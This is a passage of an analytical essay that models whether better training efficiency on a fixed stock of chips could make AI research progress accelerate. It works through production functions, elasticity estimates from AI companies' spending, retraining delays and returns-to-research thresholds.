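The bottom row is based on a literal reading of OpenAI's reported split between training and research, and it gives the 37-fold increase calculated earlier for a laboratory that freezes the frontier. If Epoch AI is right about what "training" includes, the top row is more accurate, and a laboratory would gain much less by moving compute from its final training runs to experiments.

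In the top row, experiments account for 90% of the freed compute, so the laboratory gets most of the benefit without moving any chips between teams. If every team keeps its chips, f is 0.9 and the number of experiments rises exactly tenfold, as Aschenbrenner said it would. The number would stay the same only if managers took away nine-tenths of the researchers' chips or the researchers used them for larger experiments. The second seems much more likely.

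### From a finding to a cheaper experiment

A new method starts saving compute only after researchers have seen it work, checked it at larger scales, combined it with other changes and built it into the code that everyone uses.

Checking that a gain holds at larger scales takes compute as well as time. Suppose an idea looks good in a run of 10²² FLOP, and the team repeats the test at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. The four runs take 1.11 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine-tenths of it in the last one. That is 11% of the annual total for a laboratory that uses 10²⁶ FLOP a year on experiments. A tenfold gain would save that much compute in about six weeks. A 1.1-fold gain, which saves 9% on each experiment, would take nearly 15 months.

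Most individual improvements are small, so a laboratory has good reason to test many of them in one large run. It has to test them together anyway, because their savings overlap, as the MIT team found when it removed several Transformer components at once. But an improvement that misses one run has to wait for the next, and if a run disappoints, the laboratory has to find out which change was responsible.

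How soon researchers can adopt a method depends on what it changes. Faster code for the same mathematics (which includes several of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue) can go into use as soon as someone has confirmed that it gives the same answers. A new network design takes longer, because settings tuned for the old design may no longer be the best, and researchers have to repeat their reference runs before they can compare new results with old ones. A team halfway through a series of experiments may reasonably finish it with the old method.

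A laboratory can benefit from a better training method before it trains its next flagship model. Once the method is in the shared code, the next small experiment needs less compute.

### Experiments that depend on each other

A laboratory can use an efficiency gain to run more experiments at once or to finish each one sooner. Suppose an experiment used to occupy a cluster for 30 days. After a tenfold gain, the laboratory could divide the cluster into ten parts and run ten experiments in parallel for 30 days, or run them one after another on the whole cluster for three days each. Either way, it would have ten results after 30 days.

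For ten independent experiments, such as testing ten learning rates, the two plans are about equally good. But research often proceeds in steps. A team may have to choose a mixture of training text before it can find the best learning rate for that mixture, and then check the pair in a larger model. Three such steps take 90 days with 30-day runs, however many runs the team can do in parallel, and nine days with three-day runs.

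Running experiments in parallel can reduce some of this waiting. The team could try every learning rate with every mixture at the start, though many of those experiments would turn out to be irrelevant. With ten options for each of three choices, the team would need 1,000 runs instead of 30.

A run can be shortened only so far, because each adjustment of a model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one. Spreading each adjustment over more chips speeds it up only until the chips spend most of their time exchanging results. A tenfold saving in operations may therefore shorten a run by less than tenfold, particularly if the saving comes from making the model smaller, which leaves less computation in each step to divide among the chips of a large cluster. In that case, the laboratory does better to divide the cluster and run several experiments at once.

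People also need time between runs. If every 30-day experiment needs four more days of preparation, debugging and analysis, a tenfold gain cuts the cycle from 34 days to seven, a 4.9-fold improvement. AI systems that write and check the code may shorten those four days too, but that saving would come from automation, not training efficiency.

### Retraining the largest models

Delays are longest at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. A laboratory that discovers a better network design on day ten of such a run usually has to restart the run or wait for the next model, because the parameters trained so far don't fit the new design.

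Reinforcement learning experiments usually start from a strong pretrained model, and they can't benefit from a better one until it exists. Similarly, the laboratory has to train more capable automated researchers before it can use them, although its current ones can look for further efficiencies in the meantime.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) names retraining and the limit on how many experiments can run at once as the two main obstacles to accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. It argues that better algorithms have always made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so a laboratory could shorten its runs as its methods improve. It estimates that training efficiency doubles about every six months. At that rate, a 120-day run would take 12 days after 20 months of progress, using the same chips and producing a model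 of the same quality.

The record at the frontier offers little support for this. AlexNet trained for less than a week in 2012. Training methods have improved greatly since then, yet the largest runs now last for months, because developers used both the better methods and their additional chips to train better models. Runs with a fixed target, however, have become much shorter. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the early records alone cut the time needed to reach the same loss on the same eight chips from 45 minutes to 7.8. Runs can therefore be shortened, but it is uncertain whether a frontier laboratory would choose to do so.

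Faster progress would give it a reason to, even if all it wanted was the best possible model on a given date. A run uses the methods available when it starts, so a longer run gets more compute but older methods. On a fixed set of chips, the effective compute of a run that lasts T years and ends on that date is proportional to

T × g^(−T)

where g is the yearly efficiency gain. The best length is T = 1/ln(g).

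| Efficiency gain | Best length of a run |
|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 158 days |
| 100-fold a year | 79 days |
| 10-fold a month | 13 days |

The first figure is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5, though the formula leaves out purchases of new chips, which would favour shorter runs. If methods improved tenfold every month, a 13-day run would produce a much better model than a 120-day run ending on the same day. The shorter run would have a ninth of the physical compute but would use methods more than 3,000 times as efficient. Forethought's argument holds up well in this case, because the laboratory gives up no capability by shortening its runs.

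The formula assumes that a new method is ready to use as soon as someone finds it. If checking and combining methods took a fixed two months, a model would come out at least two months after the discoveries behind it, however short its training run. Tests that use less compute might remove that delay, provided they were informative enough.

A laboratory can also avoid some retraining. OpenAI built its early reasoning models, such as o1, by training existing models further, and Epoch AI assumes this took 1% to 30% of the compute used for the original model. If the original run took 120 days, the 30% figure would mean 36 more days on the same chips at the same speed. A laboratory can therefore quickly adopt better training problems or a better way of rewarding solutions, but it still has to train a new network design from scratch.

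Reinforcement learning adds its own delay because a model can't learn from an attempt until the attempt ends. If each attempt at a long task takes a day and training requires 50 rounds of attempts in sequence, training lasts at least 50 days, however little compute each parameter update needs. Faster text generation would shorten the attempts, but not the time the model spends waiting for something else. A model learning to do AI research would often be waiting for its own experiments to finish, and more efficient training would shorten those experiments.

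## How much faster does research go with ten times as many experiments?

If an efficiency gain lets a laboratory run ten times as many experiments, its research will probably speed up by less than ten times, because the same researchers still have to think of ideas, write the code and work out what the results mean.

Economists approach such problems with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Here the inputs are research labour (the thinking, coding and judgement, by people or AI) and experiment compute, and the output is the speed at which training efficiency improves. Ryan Greenblatt gives a simple version in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

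speed = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of its present level. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. With ten times the experiment compute and the same labour, research goes 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as fast. With ten times the labour and the same compute, it goes about 3.5 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the same formula and explains that researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and that without researchers there would be nothing worth running on it.

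Greenblatt uses "labour" to mean working speed, as if every employee did everything faster. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less. The formula describes the speed of research at one moment and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Greenblatt intends it for increases of less than about 30-fold.

A laboratory with ten times the compute could also run fewer, larger experiments if those were more informative. If an efficiency gain only reduces the compute needed for small runs, the laboratory doesn't have that choice, so 2.8 is more of an upper estimate.

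### How sure is the exponent?

Greenblatt's exponents are guesses, and he considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for compute. With ten times the experiments, research would go 2 times as fast at 0.3 and 5 times as fast at 0.7. METR (2026) guesses that Anthropic's overall research and development would go twice as fast if its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. In a formula of this kind, that guess implies a labour exponent of 0.55, the same as Greenblatt's.

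A commenter replying to Whitfill and Wu's work on compute bottlenecks made a less optimistic guess: doubling Anthropic's researchers might raise its output 1.5 times, and doubling its GPUs only 1.18 times. If every further doubling of GPUs had the same effect, ten times as many GPUs would give a speed-up of 1.7 times. These figures also imply that doubling both researchers and GPUs would less than double output.

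Company spending also gives some evidence about the compute exponent. If Greenblatt's type of formula is right and a company gets as much research as it can for its money, it should divide its budget between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. Whitfill cites OpenAI's reported 2024 spending of $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which would put the compute exponent at 0.59. Using Epoch AI's assumed $2 billion for the full cost of that compute would raise it to 0.74, while counting shares given to employees as labour spending would lower it.

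At one extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to research, leaving out labour. Its justification is that compute may be the main bottleneck, though the assumption also simplifies the mathematics. If useful research grows in proportion to compute, with no duplicated effort, ten times the compute makes research go ten times as fast.

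| Basis for the estimate | Exponent on experiments | Speed with twice as many | Speed with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess in reply to Whitfill and Wu | 0.24 | 1.18 | 1.7 |
| Greenblatt, low | 0.30 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Greenblatt, best guess | 0.45 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI's reported spending | 0.59 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Greenblatt, high | 0.70 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Experiments as the only input, no duplication | 1.00 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

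AI progress as a whole would speed up by less than algorithmic research would. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of overall progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If algorithmic research goes 2.8 times as fast and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, overall progress goes (2/3 × 2.8) + 1/3, or 2.2, times as fast.

### When one input has to replace the other

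In Greenblatt's formula, every tenfold increase in experiments multiplies research speed by 2.8, whether it is the first or the fifth. That may be unrealistic. Later increases might help less if researchers run out of ideas to test, or more if they learn to replace careful thought with automated searches that try thousands of variants.

A more general formula allows for both possibilities:

speed = [a × experiments^ρ + (1 − a) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

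Here a is the weight on experiments, and ρ depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, through ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. For a company that minimizes its costs, it is the percentage by which the ratio of inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function because σ is the same at all input quantities. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Greenblatt's.

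The table keeps his weight of 0.45 on experiments and changes only the elasticity. Each speed is a multiple of the present speed. When one input increases, the other stays fixed.

| Elasticity (σ) | Ten times the experiments | Unlimited experiments | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.2 | no ceiling | 5.1 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 2.8 | no ceiling | 3.5 | no ceiling |
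| 0.89 | 2.6 | about 130 | 3.3 | about 640 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is above 1, a laboratory can make good progress with plenty of one input and little of the other. At 2.58, the first tenfold increase in experiments makes research 4.2 times as fast, and the second multiplies the speed by another 7.3, because by then research depends mainly on experiments. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. At 0.7, the second tenfold increase multiplies the speed by less than 1.5, and no number of experiments can raise it above 4 times its present level. At zero, adding experiments doesn't speed up research unless the laboratory also adds researchers.

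The same applies when labour grows and the number of experiments doesn't. If both inputs grow tenfold, research goes ten times as fast, whatever the elasticity.

For a single tenfold increase, raising the elasticity from 0.7 to 2.58 changes the result from 2.2 to 4.2, which is a narrower range than Greenblatt's range of 2 to 5 for the exponent. The elasticity matters far more after several increases in a row.

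The weight a must also describe the laboratory's present situation. Suppose its researchers already have far more good ideas than they can test, so that a is 0.9, and σ is 0.5. Ten times as many experiments would make research 5.3 times as fast, while ten times as much labour would speed it up by only 10%. Someone who thinks compute is holding research back today should therefore expect a large benefit from extra experiments, at least until labour runs short.

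### What companies' spending suggests

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from between 2014 and 2024. The main equation is

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour. If σ is 0.5, companies will use 3.2 times as much compute per employee, and their spending on compute will fall to about a third of its old level relative to wages. If σ is 2.58, compute per employee will rise about 380-fold, and spending on it will rise 38-fold relative to wages.

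The first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for doubtful data. This suggests that labour and compute substitute for each other easily. But when Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but with a standard error of 0.18 the result can't be distinguished from zero. Zero would mean that extra researchers and extra near-frontier experiments achieve nothing without each other.

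The two results conflict because they use different prices, which moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute became much cheaper, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as they would if it could replace labour. But frontier models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Under that second price, the same growth in compute spending looks like companies paying more for experiments because labour could not replace them.

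Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt the first version. Adding the size of frontier training runs to the equation drastically changes the estimated elasticity, which they argue should not happen if raw compute is the right input.

This test is weak, however, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a fixed third of training compute. Training compute is therefore both a control in the equation and part of the quantity to be explained, so only the number of employees can vary independently. The estimate of −0.10 then reflects how headcount moved with relative wages among years with similar training compute. The equation explains 98% of the variation, but much of that fit was built in by the assumption. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong, since their assumption amounts to a constant number of frontier-size experiments.

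The other data are rough as well. The headcounts don't separate researchers from sales and operations staff. Wages come partly from financial statements and partly from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which GPUs each company used in each year. One critic calculated that their method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, although the company reportedly spent $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that an undercount unrelated to prices does not bias the elasticity, but agreed that it should make people less certain of the estimates.

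Several checks gave similar answers. With data from DeepMind alone, which has the best wage records, the elasticities were 2.30 and −0.01. With data from 2020 onwards, they were 1.49 and −0.77, though the 1.49 is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. A method meant to isolate wage changes that companies didn't cause gave 2.77 and 0.13. But all these checks use the same rule for research compute.

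The method also assumes that companies buy labour and compute at market prices in the cheapest combination. The commenter who guessed 1.18 per doubling thought Anthropic got much more from extra researchers than from extra GPUs, yet spent more on the GPUs. If so, something other than current research needs must be driving its spending. Anthropic might be stockpiling compute for automated research, buying it through a partnership on special terms, or finding it hard to train and manage new staff quickly.

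### The price of an experiment, recalculated

The first version also omits the subject of the whole argument, because it treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year, although better training methods make experiments cheaper. After a commenter pointed this out, Whitfill agreed that the estimate for raw compute was wrong and replaced the price ratio w/r with

A × w/r

where A is the training-efficiency gain. With A doubling every eight months, as in Ho and colleagues' estimate, the elasticity drops from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The paper lists the same figure among its robustness checks, for a version with adjusted compute prices. It describes the results there as qualitatively similar to the others, although 0.89 is on the opposite side of 1 from 2.58.

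An elasticity of 0.89 is close enough to 1 that Greenblatt's formula is still consistent with the data. With ten times as many experiments, the two formulas also give similar research speeds, 2.6 and 2.8 times the original.

But the new figure depends on how quickly the compute needed for each experiment fell. If compute per employee and relative prices grew at steady rates, Ho's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain a year would lower the elasticity to about 0.5, while a gain of 1.6-fold a year, close to the MIT team's result for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, would raise it to about 1.4. The estimate can therefore be above or below 1, depending on how much of the efficiency gain reached experiments.

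In the near-frontier version, the correction cancels out, though Whitfill suggests that freezing the frontier might avoid this.

Deliberately varying the inputs would give better evidence. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes the general case for testing the question directly, because experts disagree so widely about it. A laboratory could randomly assign teams different compute budgets for a few months and compare the efficiency gains they found. This would measure the effect of extra experiments within the range tested, but not what happens after several tenfold increases.

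### Would scarce compute stop automated researchers?

Most of the debate is about the opposite case, in which AI supplies enormous amounts of research labour but the stock of chips stays fixed. Sceptics argue that researchers need experiments to tell which methods work, so beyond some point additional researchers, however clever, would mostly wait for results.

Epoch AI made a numerical version of this argument using Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American factories. In a note for Forethought, Davidson calculates that if AI research worked the same way, with equal weight on labour and compute, unlimited labour could make it only about six times as fast. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply limits of roughly 2 to 100 times the current speed.

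Davidson replies that factories are a poor guide. In the data behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of six, but it applies equally to any other figure from the same formula, including a high one.

Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to show easier substitution. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms can't make full use of extra workers at first, but over time find production methods that suit them. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. But they would still have to learn which reorganisations helped, and some of that learning would require experiments.

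His point about quality seems more important. Manufacturing studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster thinkers. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers were asked how much faster AI progress would go if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. At an elasticity of 0.7, that is close to the maximum gain from unlimited labour, even though no researcher would be better than the best people now. Eight guesses are too few to show whether the estimate is too high or that maximum is too low, but researchers presumably have some idea of how much their best colleagues achieve with the same chips.

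Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. An unlimited number of brilliant researchers could improve every part of the software, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. They could also work on projects that need little compute, such as better tools for using existing models. He concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. This estimate rests on his sense of what such researchers could do, so a sceptic who expects them to achieve less can accept the formula and still keep the low ceiling.

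With a thousand times the labour and the same compute, his formula gives a speed of about 10 at the low end of his range and 32 at the high end. The exact value therefore matters sooner than he suggests, since he thinks it makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. Overall, he puts the chance that effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude within a year, without extra hardware, at 10% to 40%.

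His reply that efficiency gains also multiply the number of experiments would matter most, because the objection depends on compute being fixed. But the reply works only if those experiments don't have to get bigger as frontier models do.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that the AI researchers Forethought interviewed were similarly divided. They expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour, but thought that AI could get many more insights from each unit of compute. Their estimates of the overall pace ranged from 2 to 20 times the present pace. The lower figure fits an elasticity of about 0.5, while 20 is well above the ceiling at 0.7.

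### The abacus and the slow aliens

In a comment on the Forethought note, one critic argued that a low elasticity leads to absurd results. The critic imagined an AI company with its present staff but only a man with an abacus for a computer. Its forecasters could apply the same formula and conclude that modern GPUs would make their research only about four times as fast.

Davidson answered that the formula can't be applied to the abacus case in the same way. Compute would obviously be the bottleneck and researchers would be almost worthless, so the weights would have to be different. He seems right. The example mainly shows that a ceiling depends on the starting point, which is also why the laboratory with a weight of 0.9 gained so much from extra experiments.

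The critic's historical argument is harder to answer. The compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while human research labour grew by three or four, and by less after adjusting for quality and duplicated effort. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, researchers should by now have more compute than they can use, but they keep asking for more. Davidson found this compelling and became more confident that the elasticity for raw compute is at least 0.83.

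Compute grew much faster than labour over this period, yet extra compute stayed useful throughout. The extra experiments that another tenfold increase in compute would allow are therefore unlikely to be nearly worthless.

Davidson thinks the argument is weaker if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has hardly grown. The critic's other thought experiment applies to that version too. Suppose a company has OpenAI's chips, but its staff think a tenth as fast, and the best of them is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The critic expects this company to make progress perhaps ten times more slowly. By symmetry, staff who were ten times faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as its best researchers, should make progress about ten times faster. It would be an odd coincidence if better researchers stopped helping at the level of those OpenAI employs.

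A defender of the bottleneck could reply that the two cases aren't symmetrical, because the aliens would have more compute than they could use, while OpenAI's researchers want more. Davidson considers that reply possible but doubtful, since even slow researchers could run automated searches or make every experiment larger. He also notes that experiments that depend on one another take time, an obstacle that the alien example doesn't remove.

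### Fewer wasted runs

Aschenbrenner's answer to the bottleneck is partly that better researchers would waste less compute. In a production function, this means that labour raises the value of each experiment as well as supplying ideas. He suggests that careful automated researchers could get three to ten times as much out of the same compute. Under Greenblatt's exponents, that alone would make research 1.6 to 2.8 times as fast.

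The tenfold saving would require nine-tenths of present experiment compute to be avoidable. In one small example, the Cantonese reasoning project, failed attempts took up nearly a third of the GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, so avoiding every failure would have allowed about 1.5 times as much work on the same chips. Most of a tenfold saving would have to come from choosing better experiments, stopping them sooner or making them smaller. These are plausible ways to save compute, but failure rates are a poor guide to how much they would save, because a better researcher might have skipped some of the successful runs too.

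### Why do academics contribute so little?

James Bradbury asked Aschenbrenner why tens of thousands of academics add so little to progress at the leading laboratories. Their case is a rough test of what labour can do without much compute. Suppose academics had 20 times a laboratory's effective labour but a thousandth of its experiment compute. Greenblatt's formula would put their speed at 23% of the laboratory's. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.7, their speed would be 0.6% of the laboratory's.

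If academics contribute almost nothing to frontier training methods, the lower elasticity fits better. But 20 times the people would supply much less than 20 times the labour in Greenblatt's sense, especially if, as Aschenbrenner replied, many academics work on other problems. Lack of compute can't fully explain why academics would contribute so little, because about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more compute than at least some university groups can get.

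So Bradbury's observation is better evidence that labour needs compute than it is for any particular elasticity. If a lack of compute holds academics back, though, they would gain the most from experiments that need less of it. At an elasticity of 0.7, ten times as many experiments would make the academics in this example about 9.4 times as fast, but the well-equipped laboratory only 2.2 times as fast.

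## When does reinvestment make progress accelerate?

Ten times as many experiments may make research 2.8 times as fast, but the next tenfold gain won't necessarily arrive sooner, because it may also be harder to find. Progress accelerates only if each gain adds more than enough research input to offset the extra difficulty of finding the next one.

### The feedback equation

Most forecasters start from a growth model that the economist Chad Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is

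dA/dt = A^φ × F^λ

A is efficiency, dA/dt is how quickly it rises, and F is research input, which combines labour and experiments. The exponent λ measures the loss from working in parallel. Doubling research input doubles the rate of improvement if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because people duplicate one another's work.

The exponent φ measures how past progress helps or hinders new ideas. If φ is 1, a fixed research effort raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, that percentage shrinks as efficiency rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

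Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = F^λ / A^(1−φ)

Growth is steady when the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate. Each doubling of F multiplies the top by 2^λ, and each doubling of A multiplies the bottom by 2^(1−φ). Efficiency therefore doubles λ/(1−φ) times for every doubling of research input. This ratio is the returns to research:

r = λ/(1−φ)

To keep progress at the same pace through a tenfold efficiency gain, research input has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/r). That is 3.2-fold if r is 2, tenfold if r is 1 and a hundredfold if r is 0.5. Companies have so far supplied this growth by hiring people and buying chips. If they stop both, the growth has to come from the efficiency gain itself.

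### Three loops on a fixed stock of chips

Under Greenblatt's formula, F = labour^0.55 × experiments^0.45. Suppose people still do all the research, their number stays the same, and a gain in efficiency only makes experiments cheaper. The number of experiments is then proportional to A, so F is proportional to A^0.45, and the growth rate is proportional to

A^(0.45λ) / A^(1−φ)

This rises with A if 0.45λ is greater than 1 − φ, that is, if r is greater than 1/0.45, or about 2.2. The same steps give the thresholds for the other two loops.

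| What grows with efficiency | Research input F is proportional to | Research input after a tenfold gain | Progress accelerates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | A^0.45 | 2.8-fold | r > 2.2 |
| AI labour only | A^0.55 | 3.5-fold | r > 1.8 |
| Both | A | 10-fold | r > 1 |

The first row depends on every assumption behind Aschenbrenner's sentence. Experiments must stay at a fixed level of capability, the gain must work at the scale of those experiments, and the laboratory must keep using its experiment compute for experiments.

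AI labour grows in proportion to A only if AI systems do all the research and a tenfold gain in training efficiency comes with a tenfold increase in the work they can do on the same chips. That could mean ten times as many copies, or fewer copies that are faster or cleverer. If better models made labour grow as the square of A, the threshold in the middle row would fall from 1.8 to 0.9. The middle row is also based on a constant number of useful experiments, which is what would happen if experiments had to grow in size with the frontier.

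The threshold in the bottom row depends on both sets of assumptions, except the assumption that the number of experiments stays constant. It is the lowest threshold because, under these assumptions, every input to research grows as fast as efficiency.

### How long does each order of magnitude take?

In all three loops, the growth rate is proportional to A^s, where

s = (1 − φ) × (kr − 1)

and k is 0.45, 0.55 or 1, the exponent on A in the table. Each tenfold gain multiplies the growth rate by 10^s, so the next order of magnitude takes 10^(−s) times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the next four take the following times, in months.

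| s | First OOM | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 years |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 12 | 19 | 30 | 48 | 76 | 15.4 years |

Progress in the bottom row doesn't stop, but the fifth order of magnitude takes more than six years.

Being above a threshold may make little practical difference. Forethought's median guesses of 0.6 for λ and 0.75 for φ give an r of 2.4, above all three thresholds. If only experiments grow, s is 0.02 and each order of magnitude takes 95% as long as the one before. If only AI labour grows, it takes 83% as long, and if both grow, 45%.

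At s = 0.2, the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many orders of magnitude would fit into 2.7 years. Such a point is called a singularity, and it is a sign that the equation no longer describes anything real. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the problem to the assumption that improvements feed back continuously. In practice, AI systems have to find an improvement, and the laboratory has to build it into a successor, before the successor can help find the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, no finite improvement per cycle can produce a singularity, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

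Suppose a cycle takes three months. In the top row, the fifth order of magnitude takes only 1.9 months, so the equation includes help from AI researchers that the laboratory hasn't trained yet. Gains that let existing models run on less compute have a shorter cycle.

A constant λ is also doubtful when the number of researchers increases enormously. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models assume every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. But a million AI researchers may not find a million useful tasks to do at the same time. The post still predicts that automated research will produce an explosion, but finds that this limit weakens the usual empirical case for it.

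### When labour and experiments are poor substitutes

The first two thresholds depend on Greenblatt's formula, in which the elasticity of substitution is 1. If that elasticity is below 1 and only AI labour grows, research input eventually levels off. Whitfill and Wu concluded that a software intelligence explosion would then require φ to be above 1. But if φ were above 1, progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers and no AI help, which they thought fairly implausible.

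A commenter on their article replied that an explosion is possible even with a low elasticity. When software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments and has twice as much AI labour. Written as an equation, with K_res for the compute used in experiments and K_inf for the compute that runs the AI researchers, this is

dA/dt = A^φ × F(A × K_res, A × K_inf)^λ

The two inputs grow in proportion, so neither becomes a bottleneck. Doubling both doubles F whatever the elasticity, and dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ+λ). Progress accelerates if φ + λ > 1, which is the same condition as r > 1. In the commenter's simplified version, λ is 1, so progress accelerates if φ > 0.

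Another participant doubted that the two would improve together, and expected smaller efficiency gains for experiments than for AI labour. The first commenter then gave each its own efficiency:

dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp × F(A_exp × K_res, A_cog × K_inf)^λ

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog × F(A_exp × K_res, A_cog × K_inf)^λ

A_exp is the efficiency of experiments and A_cog the efficiency of AI labour. In Whitfill's analysis, if the elasticity of substitution between the two is low, AI labour explodes only if φ_exp + λ and φ_cog + λ are both above 1, setting aside the implausible case in which φ_cog alone is above 1. If the elasticity is above 1, only one of the sums needs to exceed 1, because the faster-improving input can replace the other. Whitfill said the argument changed his mind about how much poor substitution matters.

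Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, with a weight of 0.45 on experiments, and AI labour becomes 1,000 times as efficient. If each experiment still needs as much compute as before, research goes 2.2 times as fast. If each needs a tenth as much, research goes 22 times as fast, and if each needs a thousandth as much, it goes 1,000 times as fast. Nearly all of the speedup therefore depends on reducing the compute each experiment needs.

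Participants disagreed about whether that would happen. One argued that, to a first approximation, experiments on small changes to architecture or data should become cheaper at about the same rate as AI labour. Another replied that most experiments consist of training while most AI labour consists of inference, and the two may improve at different speeds. The difference might shrink if more experiments involved generating data with a trained model, which is inference. The first participant's argument also fails if useful experiments must grow as frontier models do, unless the laboratory stops making its frontier models larger.

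Cunningham and colleagues also separate training efficiency from inference efficiency. Better inference lets a laboratory run more AI researchers, who may then improve training. This extra loop could make progress accelerate when the direct one is too weak to do so alone, but they cite evidence that it is currently weak too. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, AI agents found cheap improvements at first but mostly stopped progressing after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. But people had already worked on this small program for two years, so it may have had fewer easy gains left than a company's own code.

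With several kinds of efficiency, a strong loop in one can make up for a weak loop in another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors that make one another more productive, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. It shows that growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these loops outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulations, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This is a forecast for a growing economy, so it doesn't show that software can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Ord's objection about generation times is stronger here, since new chips take longer to arrive than new software.

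### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across language models grew threefold. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues get an r of about 1 because they put the growth of efficiency, staff and chips all at roughly threefold.

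Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by the number of published papers. This gave central estimates above 1 for computer vision, game-playing and language models, but with wide margins of error. Papers are a crude measure. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which came from computer vision research, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work behind the progress. Company data leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. If so, total research input grew more slowly than input measured from company data, and r is higher.

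Estimates of r based on staff and raw compute need a different threshold. While companies were buying more chips, better methods were also reducing the compute each experiment needed, so the historical data already include whatever effect this had. In the equation, that effect is part of A^φ, and adding it as a new source of acceleration would count it twice. Automation therefore adds only AI labour, and r has to be above 1.8 for progress to accelerate, even if experiments continue to need less compute.

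The next table uses Greenblatt's exponents and assumes that staff and compute both triple every year. In the first row, experiments have grown in size along with the frontier, so the number of experiments has stayed constant. The laboratory now holds the frontier fixed.

| How to count experiments | r if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | r if it grows 10-fold a year | r needed, with AI labour and cheaper experiments |
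|---|---|---|---|
| Near-frontier experiments | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Raw compute | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
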